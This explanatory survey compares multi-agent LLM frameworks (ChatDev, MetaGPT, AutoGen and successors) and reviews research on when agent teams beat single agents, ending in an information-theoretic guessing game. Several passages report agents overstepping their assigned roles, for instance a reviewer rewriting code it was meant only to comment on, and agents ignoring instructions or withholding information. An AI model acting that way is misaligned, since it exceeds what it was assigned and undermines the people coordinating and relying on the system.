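In Qian and colleagues' study, people comparing pairs of programs preferred ChatDev's in 88% of cases and MetaGPT's in 8%. GPT-4, judging the same kind of pairs, preferred ChatDev's in only 57%. The human ratings do not settle which system is better, because these programs came from the GPT-3.5 runs and Hong and colleagues' raters judged different programs.

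### Later comparisons

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who belonged to neither team, tested both systems in *E2EDev*. They wrote 244 detailed requirements for 46 popular web projects and checked the results with 703 automatic tests that click, type and drag as a user would. The table gives the percentage of requirements that each system met in full, alongside the percentage for the same model answering a single prompt.

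| Model | Model alone | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 43.3 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-70B | 35.8 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 22.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

ChatDev clearly improved on the plain model in only one of six cases, and with GPT-4o it cost about twelve times as much. GPT-Engineer, a single-agent program that ChatDev had easily beaten in 2023, did better than ChatDev with five of the six models.

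MetaGPT's near-total failure should be interpreted with some caution. Hong and colleagues had warned that their system lacked agents for user interfaces, and this benchmark consists entirely of web pages. The tests also find buttons and text fields by exact identifiers, so a working program could fail if an agent had dropped those identifiers. Liu and colleagues observed that the product manager agent kept rewriting or shortening the requirements, despite instructions to restate them.

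The engineer did not reliably follow the architect either. Inconsistent code, such as missing files, caused 44% of MetaGPT's failures, and in over 43% of those cases the engineer had ignored the architect's file structure. Hong and colleagues expected documents to prevent misunderstandings, but a document coordinates two agents only if the second one follows it. In ChatDev, the programmer received general guidance from the executive agent but not the detailed analysis of the requirements, and ChatDev's programs were among those that most often left out required features.

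*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused ChatDev's own dataset with two small open models, but averaged the three component scores instead of multiplying them. ChatDev scored 0.755 with a Qwen model and 0.745 with a Llama model, against 0.666 and 0.685 for MetaGPT. ChatDev has thus led in both of these later comparisons, though by much less on its own dataset than in 2023. The results with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 make it less likely that MetaGPT only needed a stronger model to catch up. None of these comparisons used the best models of 2026, which might work better within either structure or depend on it less.

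Even a fair comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT would reveal little about division of labour, because they also differ in their tools and engineering quality. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by building three designs, with one or several agents, on the same tools and giving them 50 recent Python projects to recreate. The best design met about half of the requirements, and the results depended heavily on how the work was split up. The designs failed mainly because agents overlooked requirements and did not check their own work properly. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven newer frameworks on ChatDev's dataset and found the most balanced results in OpenHands, which uses a single agent.

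### When agents do each other's jobs

A role prompt can only divide the work if the agents keep to it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for cases where an agent did another role's work. One ChatDev reviewer, for example, was supposed only to comment on the code but rewrote it. Agents overstepped their roles in this way at least once in 42.67% of ChatDev's tasks with the Qwen model and in 25.33% of MetaGPT's tasks with the Llama model, but the difference could come from the models as much as from the frameworks.

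Tasks with overstepping took 86% longer and scored about 21% lower. This could be because difficult tasks make agents more likely to step outside their roles, so Yang and colleagues also intervened to keep agents in role. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded how these numbers changed when they added a role prompt, and averaged the change over many examples. While an agent was writing, they added this average to the model's internal numbers, more strongly whenever a detector estimated that the agent was leaving its role. In ChatDev with Qwen, overstepping fell to 7.75% of tasks, quality rose from 0.755 to 0.838, and average task time fell from 341 to 211 seconds.

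This is better evidence that keeping to roles improves the work than Qian and colleagues' ablation provides. It does not fully remove the earlier confound, because the adjustment strengthens the effect of the whole role prompt, including any task advice it contains.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces roles through the computer's access controls rather than relying on prompts, because a team's score can hide one agent doing another's work. It divides the rights to read the full requirements, edit the files and certify the result among the planner, the executor and the verifier, so that no agent has all three.

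*Global Coherence* (2026) includes a new analysis of their runs, with six models and 28 tasks. Removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. These losses are clear, but the designers had made the roles necessary by splitting up the information and the permissions. A single agent that could read everything passed 31.1% of tasks, against 36.0% for the full team, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger under the benchmark's standard grading (15.9% against 35.4%), mainly because single agents often left out the verifier's sign-off.

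### The projects in 2026

Both projects have moved away from the original simulated company. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* turned ChatDev into a general platform on which users can assemble their own teams of agents without writing code. According to ChatDev's repository, this version came out on 7 January 2026, and the original company of executives and programmers is kept as a separate "legacy" version.

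MetaGPT became the basis of a commercial product. Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms* reports that MetaGPT's developer, DeepWisdom, released an app-building service called MGX in February 2025 and renamed it Atoms in January 2026. The service still assigns agents roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer. The open-source framework has received less attention. In May 2026, beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* listed it as "dying", with no code changes since 21 January.

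DeepWisdom organises its own staff differently. Its founder, Wu Chenglin, told an interviewer that strict divisions of labour had created hidden costs in earlier jobs. According to Cheng, the company prefers generalists, and fewer than 15 core employees work across the interface, servers, algorithms and testing to reduce handovers.

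## AutoGen and the choice of who speaks next

In ChatDev and MetaGPT, the code fixes the order in which agents work. AutoGen, a toolkit from Microsoft Research and several universities, leaves that order to the application's developer. The developer can let a language model choose the next speaker as the conversation develops. The agents can then work in an order that nobody specified beforehand, which is the closest the framework comes to unplanned coordination.

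### Agents that reply automatically

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) builds every application from "conversable agents", which can receive messages and reply to them. A language model, a person or a tool can produce the reply, and a developer can combine all three in one agent. Two ready-made agents cover the most common case. The assistant agent uses a model. The user proxy agent passes on a person's input or, if there is none, runs any code in the assistant's message and returns the output.

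In AutoGen, an agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender, so two agents can take turns without a separate program to decide who speaks next. For example, if a user wants a chart of share prices, the assistant writes a Python script, the proxy runs it and returns an error message, and the assistant sends a corrected script. The exchange continues until a stopping condition is met.

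Wu and colleagues call their approach conversation programming. The developer defines the agents, then specifies how they interact, using code, plain-language instructions or both. The assistant's standing instructions, for example, tell it to fix code that failed and to write "TERMINATE" when the task is complete. Code can cap the number of automatic replies or make an agent consult a third agent before it answers.

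The two kinds of control often work together. In a question-answering system built with AutoGen, the proxy looks up passages and the assistant answers from them. If the passages don't contain the answer, the assistant is instructed to write "UPDATE CONTEXT", and the proxy's code fetches more passages when it detects that phrase. About 19.4% of the questions in Wu and colleagues' test triggered this step.

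A model can ignore a plain-language instruction, as CAMEL's agents sometimes did. Wu and colleagues show the same problem with two agents playing chess. The agents had instructions to make sure that both sides made legal moves, but illegal moves still disrupted the game. A third agent solved this by checking each move against the rules and sending back an error for any illegal move.

Code is stricter, but it can misread what an agent means. In one example from Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen's successor, a group chat ends as soon as the reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve", even if the full message is "I can't approve this yet".

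### The group chat manager

Once a third agent joins, replying to the sender is no longer enough, because someone has to decide who goes next. AutoGen gives this job to a group chat manager, which repeats three steps:

1. It selects one agent to speak.
2. It asks that agent for a reply.
3. It broadcasts the reply to all the other agents.

In the dynamic version of the chat, the manager chooses the next speaker by prompting a language model with the conversation so far and the available roles.

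For example, a group with a planner, a coder and a critic might be asked to remove duplicate customers from a spreadsheet. The manager first picks the planner, which proposes treating customers with the same email address as duplicates. The coder writes a script to do this. The critic objects that couples sometimes share an email address. Since the fault lies in the plan, the manager picks the planner again, and it proposes comparing names as well. The coder then changes the script, and the critic accepts it.

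In a second run, the user's request already explains how to recognise a duplicate. The manager starts with the coder and never calls on the planner. The critic notices that the script crashes on empty cells, the coder fixes it, and the critic accepts the new version.

Nobody specified either order in advance. But the role prompts keep the coder's job and the critic's job the same in both runs, so only the sequence of turns is unplanned.

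A manager model chooses each speaker, so the agents don't work out even the speaking order among themselves. They all follow its choice, which keeps two agents from talking at once. The critic can't interrupt the coder, but it can influence the manager by writing that the plan needs another look.

### A pilot with 12 tasks

Wu and colleagues tested dynamic group chat on 12 tasks they wrote by hand. One task asked how much a person would have earned by buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest. The group consisted of a user proxy, a critic, an engineer that wrote code and an agent that ran it.

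The AutoGen paper compared two prompts for choosing the next speaker. The role-play prompt presents the choice as part of a role-playing exercise. The task-based prompt joins the role information, the conversation and the next speaker's task into one text. A third system in the comparison had only an assistant and a user proxy.

| System | Tasks solved, GPT-4 | Model calls per task, GPT-4 | Tasks solved, GPT-3.5 | Model calls per task, GPT-3.5 |
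|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 9 of 12 | 6.8 | 8 of 12 | 9.9 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 11 of 12 | 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 5.3 |
| Group chat, task-based prompt | 8 of 12 | 4.0 | 7 of 12 | 4.0 |

The role-play prompt solved the most tasks with both models. Wu and colleagues also say it needed fewer model calls than the task-based prompt, but by their own figures it needed more. Only the two-agent system needed more calls than the role-play prompt.

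Twelve tasks are too few to establish that one prompt is better. With GPT-4, the role-play prompt solved three more tasks than the other prompt. Even in the best case for the role-play prompt, where it also solved every task the other did, the difference could easily be luck, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The GPT-3.5 results point in the same direction but add little independent evidence because they come from the same 12 tasks.

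Wu and colleagues also report that the two-agent system failed to terminate 3 times with GPT-4 and 9 times with GPT-3.5, while neither group chat had any such failures. In the failed run they print, the agents repeat themselves, much as CAMEL's agents kept saying goodbye. These failures probably explain many of the extra calls.

Wu and colleagues also did not run the same four agents in a fixed order, with the engineer followed by the executor and then the critic, so the pilot does not show whether choosing speakers freely is useful. If the fixed order had also solved 11 tasks, the benefit would have come from having a critic or a reliable way to stop, and the manager's choices would have added nothing.

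### Dividing labour or running code

AutoGen's best-known result is on MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems. A GPT-4 assistant paired with a user proxy solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. The assistant wrote Python programs, which could use a symbolic algebra library, and the proxy ran them. The proxy needed no language model for this, so the pair amounts to one agent with a tool for running code, and the gain of 14.3 percentage points is not evidence that dividing labour between agents helps.

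Wu and colleagues' smaller comparisons also suggest that running code mattered more than conversation between agents. They gave several systems two hard problems, three times each. AutoGen was right in five of the six attempts, and ChatGPT with its built-in code interpreter was right in two. A system in which three agents debated the answer without tools got none right. On 120 difficult problems, the debating agents did worse than GPT-4 alone. But so did a single agent built with the LangChain toolkit that could run Python, so running code doesn't guarantee a better result.

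Wu and colleagues also tried CAMEL and MetaGPT on mathematics problems. In their tests, CAMEL failed in most cases, mainly because its agents could not run code, and they concluded that conversation with simple role playing is not enough. MetaGPT started developing software for the problem it was given and usually never solved it.

The second application used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant chose each action and an executor carried it out. With GPT-3.5, this pair completed 54% of 134 tasks on average, the same as ReAct, an earlier method in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting. Adding a third "grounding" agent raised the average to 69%. It also raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 63% to 77%.

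The grounding agent supplied basic facts about the world, such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it." It supplied them at the start and whenever the assistant had chosen the same action three times in a row. Wu and colleagues selected these facts after studying the system's failures. The largest improvement, from 50% to 78%, came in tasks that require examining an object, which the quoted hint addresses. A few lines of code could have inserted the same hints into a single agent's prompt, so the experiment shows that well-chosen hints help but does not show whether they need to come from a separate agent.

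On web-browsing tasks, an assistant and an executor succeeded 52.8% of the time, 3.6 percentage points below a method that prompts a model to criticise its own work. In both this test and ALFWorld, splitting the work between a model and an executor did no better than a method that could already act in the same environment.

The third application is better evidence for dividing labour. OptiGuide answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier stopped shipping to a coffee roastery. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer, which writes code. A Safeguard agent checks whether the code is safe, and the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to explain the result. If the Safeguard flags the code or the code fails, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer.

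Wu and colleagues compared this design with one agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most of the unsafe code and raises few false alarms. The separate Safeguard improved the score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5. The gain probably came from giving the check its own prompt and context, since the extra agent had no new tool or list of hints drawn from past failures. The gain was much smaller with the stronger model, and might shrink further with 2026 models. A single agent that checked the code in a fresh call to the model might do as well, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

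An expert programmer needed about 1.5 minutes per question with OptiGuide and more than 4.5 minutes with ChatGPT's code interpreter. OptiGuide was faster because ChatGPT could not run the specialised optimisation software, so the programmer had to copy the code and run it by hand. Each system answered 8 of 10 questions correctly.

### AutoGen's successors

AutoGen's first public preview appeared in September 2023. In November 2024, AG2 split off from AutoGen's code as a separate project, while Microsoft continued its own version. Microsoft (2025) replaced the original group chat in a rewrite that January. One new class has the agents speak in a fixed rotation, and another, SelectorGroupChat, uses a model to pick the next speaker.

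Later in 2025 Microsoft merged AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for business applications, to form Microsoft Agent Framework. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu promised AutoGen users bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features. AutoGen's repository now describes the project as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework.

Free group chat remained available after this move, though not all of it at first. Microsoft's migration guide for AutoGen users at one point listed model-driven speaker selection as still in development. The current documentation includes it, along with fixed rotation and selection by code. Microsoft (2026) declared group chat stable in version 1.0 of the framework, released in April. The orchestrator still broadcasts each reply to every agent, as AutoGen's manager did.

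Microsoft's framework also offers a pattern called Magentic, which gives the manager more to decide. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the manager plans the task and divides it among the specialists. After each round it reviews their progress, and it makes a new plan if they are stuck. The developer limits the number of rounds, stalls and restarts. The specialists' roles remain fixed. In Microsoft's example, the researcher's instructions rule out quantitative analysis, and only the coder has a tool for running code.

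AG2 moved further from free group chat. AG2's *Release History* places the original framework, now called AG2 Classic, in maintenance mode, though it still supports group chat. The redesigned version 1.0 has four built-in types of conversation, and AG2's *Adapters Overview* presents one of them, the workflow, as the modern equivalent of group chat. In a workflow, the developer defines a transition graph, a set of rules that picks the next speaker based on what has just happened. Groups can instead take turns in rotation. Only one type of conversation lets agents speak in any order, and AG2 restricts it to exactly two participants.

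AG2's main stated reason for the redesign is that the architecture inherited from AutoGen made newer standards hard to adopt, so the redesign doesn't show that free group chat performed badly. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* adds that a transition graph is easier to reason about and to save. A model can still influence the order of turns in the new version. In one example, an agent that sorts incoming requests can choose to call a tool named "escalate", which passes the conversation to a security reviewer that the developer specified in advance.

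## How often agent teams fail and when they beat one agent

Most of the evidence on CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen comes from the teams that built them, who wanted to show what their agents could do. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied failures in more than 1,600 traces, or complete records of runs, which they collected from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2.

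### What goes wrong in a team

Cemri and colleagues read 150 traces closely and sorted the problems into 14 types. Human annotators agreed well on how to apply these types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the bulk of the traces. The 14 types fall into three classes:

| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
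|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Agents repeat steps, miss the point at which to stop or ignore the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague or does something other than what it had reasoned it should do |
| Verification | About 24% | No agent checks the result, or the check misses an error |

Agents that disobeyed their role prompts accounted for less than 2% of failures. Yang and colleagues found far more agents overstepping their roles in ChatDev, but they used small open models and counted every task in which this happened at least once.

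Agents can keep to their roles and still fail to coordinate. In one case, a supervisor agent held a user's account details, and a phone agent operated the user's phone app. The supervisor asked the phone agent to look up some contacts and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. The login failed. Although the agents had the same goal and, between them, all the information they needed, the phone agent didn't tell the supervisor which format the app required, and the supervisor didn't ask.

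Cemri and colleagues also give failure rates for six systems, which ran on models of the GPT-4o generation:

| System | Test | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Olympiad mathematics problems | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT | Small programs | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | Questions for a general assistant | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | The same small programs | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | Bugs in real software | 74.7% |
| AppWorld's agent team | Tasks in everyday apps | 86.7% |

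Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because only ChatDev and MetaGPT took the same test. The table also doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed. Olympiad problems are hard for one agent too, so a high failure rate on them may have little to do with teamwork.

The shares of the three classes are also approximate. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that model judges can disagree about which type of failure occurred even when given the same answers and definitions. Failed runs often finish without an error message, so a judge has to infer the cause from the text.

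### Teams whose members need each other

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination in an online role-playing game. Five people wrote 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents. The agents differ in skills, starting items and positions on the map, and no agent has everything its team needs. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into swords and an axe. Each agent takes one action per round, such as moving, mining or sending a message, and a task allows 25 to 55 rounds. Agents can't see one another's observations or past actions, so they must share what they know by chat.

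Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 52.0% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini in 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B in 20.0%. All four are small or old by December 2026 standards, and stronger models may well do better.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much of the team's effort contributed to the result. They start with the action that completed the task and work backwards, one round at a time. In each round, a language model identifies the actions that made an already counted action possible, and these are counted too. The score is the share of all actions that contributed. In one example, a lumberjack gave logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who needed them to make their own items. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed, for a score of 44.4%.

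Gemini 3 Flash had the best average score, 0.320. This average mostly reflects how often teams failed, because every failed task counts as zero, however useful the actions in it were. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of the model's agents' actions contributed to success, but in successful runs the score was 0.609 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.653 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures may be too high, because the judge was told to count actions that helped only marginally. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 decisions.

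Sending more messages did not guarantee better coordination. GPT-5 Mini's teams sent 44.1 messages per task and came third, while Gemini 3 Flash's teams sent 11.0. Shu and colleagues found that stale or redundant messages were the most common communication error in Gemini's traces (37.7%). For example, one agent asked a wizard whether it had the sticks for a staff the wizard had already made.

Gemini's teams still depended on chat, succeeding in only 22.9% of tasks without it. Giving these silent teams a plan written by people did not help (17.6%), probably because the agents could not tell one another when the plan had stopped working. When one agent could see all the messages and coordinate the others, success rose to 60.0%.

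A single agent given every role and item succeeded in 28.6% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for the normal team. These figures probably come from different sets of tasks, because 28.6% corresponds to 10 of 35 tasks and Shu and colleagues used a 35-task subset for other experiments. The normal team solved 19 tasks in that subset, so its lead is about the same either way. Removing the information about the agents' different roles reduced the team's successes on the subset from 19 to 16. Removing the game's documentation had a much larger effect, cutting success to 29.4%.

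### Why the single agent needs the same resources

As with CAMEL and MetaGPT, a team's lead over one agent may come from extra computation instead of the division of labour.

If an agent solves a programming problem in 40% of independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. One agent can therefore reach 87% if automatic tests can pick out a working program. A team of four that scored 70% would beat a single attempt by one agent, but it would be a worse use of the same computation than four separate attempts.

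A fair test of one agent against a team has to use the same model for both. It also has to equalise the total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, or at least report how success changes with that total. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a set of 48 business and software tasks, runs one agent and four team systems on the same models, including GPT-6 Luna. Even with the same model, a team can use several times as many tokens as one agent.

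In each round of AgentWorld, a team of ten can take ten actions, while a lone agent takes one. The lone agent ran for 28.0 rounds on average and Gemini's normal team for 26.4, so the team probably had several times as many actions. The result shows that a team gets more done within a limited number of rounds, which matters if time is short. It doesn't show what one agent could achieve with as many actions as the team.

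*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents often matched or beat teams that had the same tools and retrieved documents, at much lower cost. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding that agents debating an answer do not reliably beat a single model that answers several times and takes the most common result.

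### A controlled comparison on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues set out to make the fair comparison themselves. They ran nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same prompts and tools in five designs:

- **Single agent:** one agent does all the work.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
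- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task, checks the agents' work and combines it.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send some messages to one another.

The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

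| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
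| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%. The results for software bugs and command-line tasks are less certain than the rest because each combination there ran on only 20 tasks.

The traces suggest why teams did well on financial analysis and badly on crafting. A question about a merger has parts that agents can research separately. One agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third examines the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent had to follow these leads one after another and often covered too few of them.

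In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into place. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents sent messages but made no progress, because looking up the recipe was nearly instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

### Were the budgets really equal?

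Kim and colleagues write that every design had the same token budget, with an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. They report that the teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than the single agent. They also report that the single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised team, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would have been almost equal.

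This may be because the designs had equal limits but the teams used more of theirs. The study also describes matching the maximum number of steps, and the centralised team averaged 27.7 turns against 7.2 for the single agent.

If the teams did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against dividing that kind of work among agents. In that case, some of the gains in financial analysis may have come from the extra computation, but extra computation alone cannot explain them, because the same designs did not bring similar gains on the other five benchmarks.

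### How errors spread

When one agent makes an error, the next can assume it is correct. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. They attribute the lower figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which checks the agents' work before combining it.

These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues divided a team's rate of failed tasks by the single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimate of extra work also did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

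Centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, lost track of information from earlier in the task in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents. But extra channels of communication introduced other errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents received messages from both the orchestrator and one another.

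Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did better when the workers had the strong model than when the orchestrator did. This was true of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. In web research with Anthropic's models, a weaker orchestrator in charge of stronger agents scored 0.42, while a team of only strong models scored 0.32. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed centralised teams did worse than uniformly strong ones.

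### Organising agents for hard mathematics

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used GPT-6.1 Sol to test ideas from research on human organisations. They gave it 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%.

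Agents that share their ideas tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stick to it even if it leads nowhere. Copies of the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same mistakes. The phased system addresses this weakness by first looking for alternative approaches and then having a team check each promising answer. This gives the agents some of the benefits of both working apart and working together.

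On 23 problems, the three rates correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solutions. The rise from 8 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-problem gap between the ordinary team and the phased organisation is weaker evidence, since even in the best case a gap of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The rates also do not distinguish the effect of good organisation from that of extra computation. A system that explores several approaches and has a team check the results may well use more tokens than agents working alone. The 78% supports the phased design only to the extent that the other systems used a similar number of tokens.

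In another comparison, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams on a test called ProgramLab. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. Researchers who study human organisations use the term contingency theory for the idea that no structure is best for every kind of work. Adding agents can't explain the gain, although one structure may have used more tokens than the other.

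### Which tasks suit a team

Teams have the clearest advantage over a single agent on work that agents can do in parallel. A task's difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a team will help. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and crafting (0.419) scored almost the same. Yet every kind of team they tested did better than a single agent on the financial tasks and worse on the crafting tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

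Teams also do better when they can check a proposed answer. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where many answers are numbers. The phased mathematics system also relies on checking. When the answer is ordinary text, a reviewer built on the same model as the writer may share the writer's mistake and approve it.

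Another reason to use a team is that no single agent can do or see everything. AgentWorld and TeamBench impose this limit by design, so a team's success there does not mean that splitting up an ordinary task would help. Some real tasks do have this limit, for example when agents work for different people who can't share all their files.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule: once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends not to help. There is less room for improvement, while the overhead of exchanging messages remains. The rule fits the results for software bugs and crafting, but not for office tasks, where a single agent solved 62.9% and the decentralised team did slightly better.

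The statistical support for this rule is also modest. The rule depends on how the single agent's success rate interacts with the number of agents, and that effect was no longer significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for their 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The same caution applies to their finding that teams struggle when a task involves many tools. The centralised team lost far more on the command-line tasks, which had the fewest tools (2), than on the office tasks, which had the most (16).

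Even on a suitable task, a team can become too large. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns T that n agents need as T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the team. The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with a measured 7.2 for a single agent, although the ten-agent figure is extrapolated from much smaller teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

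*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point in web development. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total token use increased throughout. However, a team that uses fewer tokens per agent does not necessarily build a better website.

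## Measuring role differentiation in a group guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses agents' behaviour to test whether they did different jobs that fitted together or simply had more attempts at the task. A team's score alone cannot distinguish between the two. Groups of ten agents play a guessing game, and Riedl uses statistical tests to check whether their guesses jointly carry information that no single agent's guesses carry.

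### A game that identical players lose

The game comes from a psychology study, *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011). Groups of 2 to 17 students tried to reach a hidden number between 51 and 100. Each student entered a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others, and a computer compared the sum with the target. Everyone then saw the same feedback, which was the exact error in half of the games and "too high" or "too low" in the other half. The students could adjust their numbers for up to 15 rounds. They all succeeded or failed together, so this is a common-interest game.

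Suppose two agents' guesses have to add up to 7. Both guess 4, and the sum of 8 is too high. Both drop to 3, and the sum of 6 is too low, so both go back to 4. As long as they respond identically, the sum alternates between 8 and 6. If one agent stays at 4 while the other drops to 3, they reach 7 immediately.

Knowing the exact error does not solve the problem. With a target of 60 and two guesses of 25, the sum is 10 too low. If both agents add the missing 10, the sum is 70, and if both then subtract 10, it is 50 again. In general, if the two agents correct fractions k₁ and k₂ of an error e, the next error is

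e × (1 − (k₁ + k₂)).

If both agents correct the full error e, the error becomes −e every time. The error disappears when the fractions they correct add up to 1, for instance when one agent makes the whole correction and the other makes none. Two half corrections would also work, but the agents would have to know that there are two of them, and they could not split an odd error evenly in whole numbers.

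Members of large human groups divided the work unequally without being told to, with some largely ceasing to change their numbers while others kept adjusting. Those who stopped often said they expected someone else to react. Groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted reached the target faster. The evidence for this division of labour is limited because only four of the 18 groups had ten or more members.

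### Information that only a pair carries

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. If Y always copies a fair coin flip X, knowing X determines Y, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If X and Y are independent, it is 0.

The time-delayed form, I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊ℓ), compares one variable now with another ℓ rounds later. Riedl mainly uses ℓ = 1. This quantity is positive if an agent's current guess helps predict whether the group will overshoot in the next round.

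Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Un₁ + Un₂ + Red + Syn

Partial information decomposition divides the information from two sources into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) is available from only one of the sources, redundant information (Red) from either, and synergistic information (Syn) only from the two together.

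The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "on". The small guessing game can produce it. Let each of the two agents choose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Hits 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | No |

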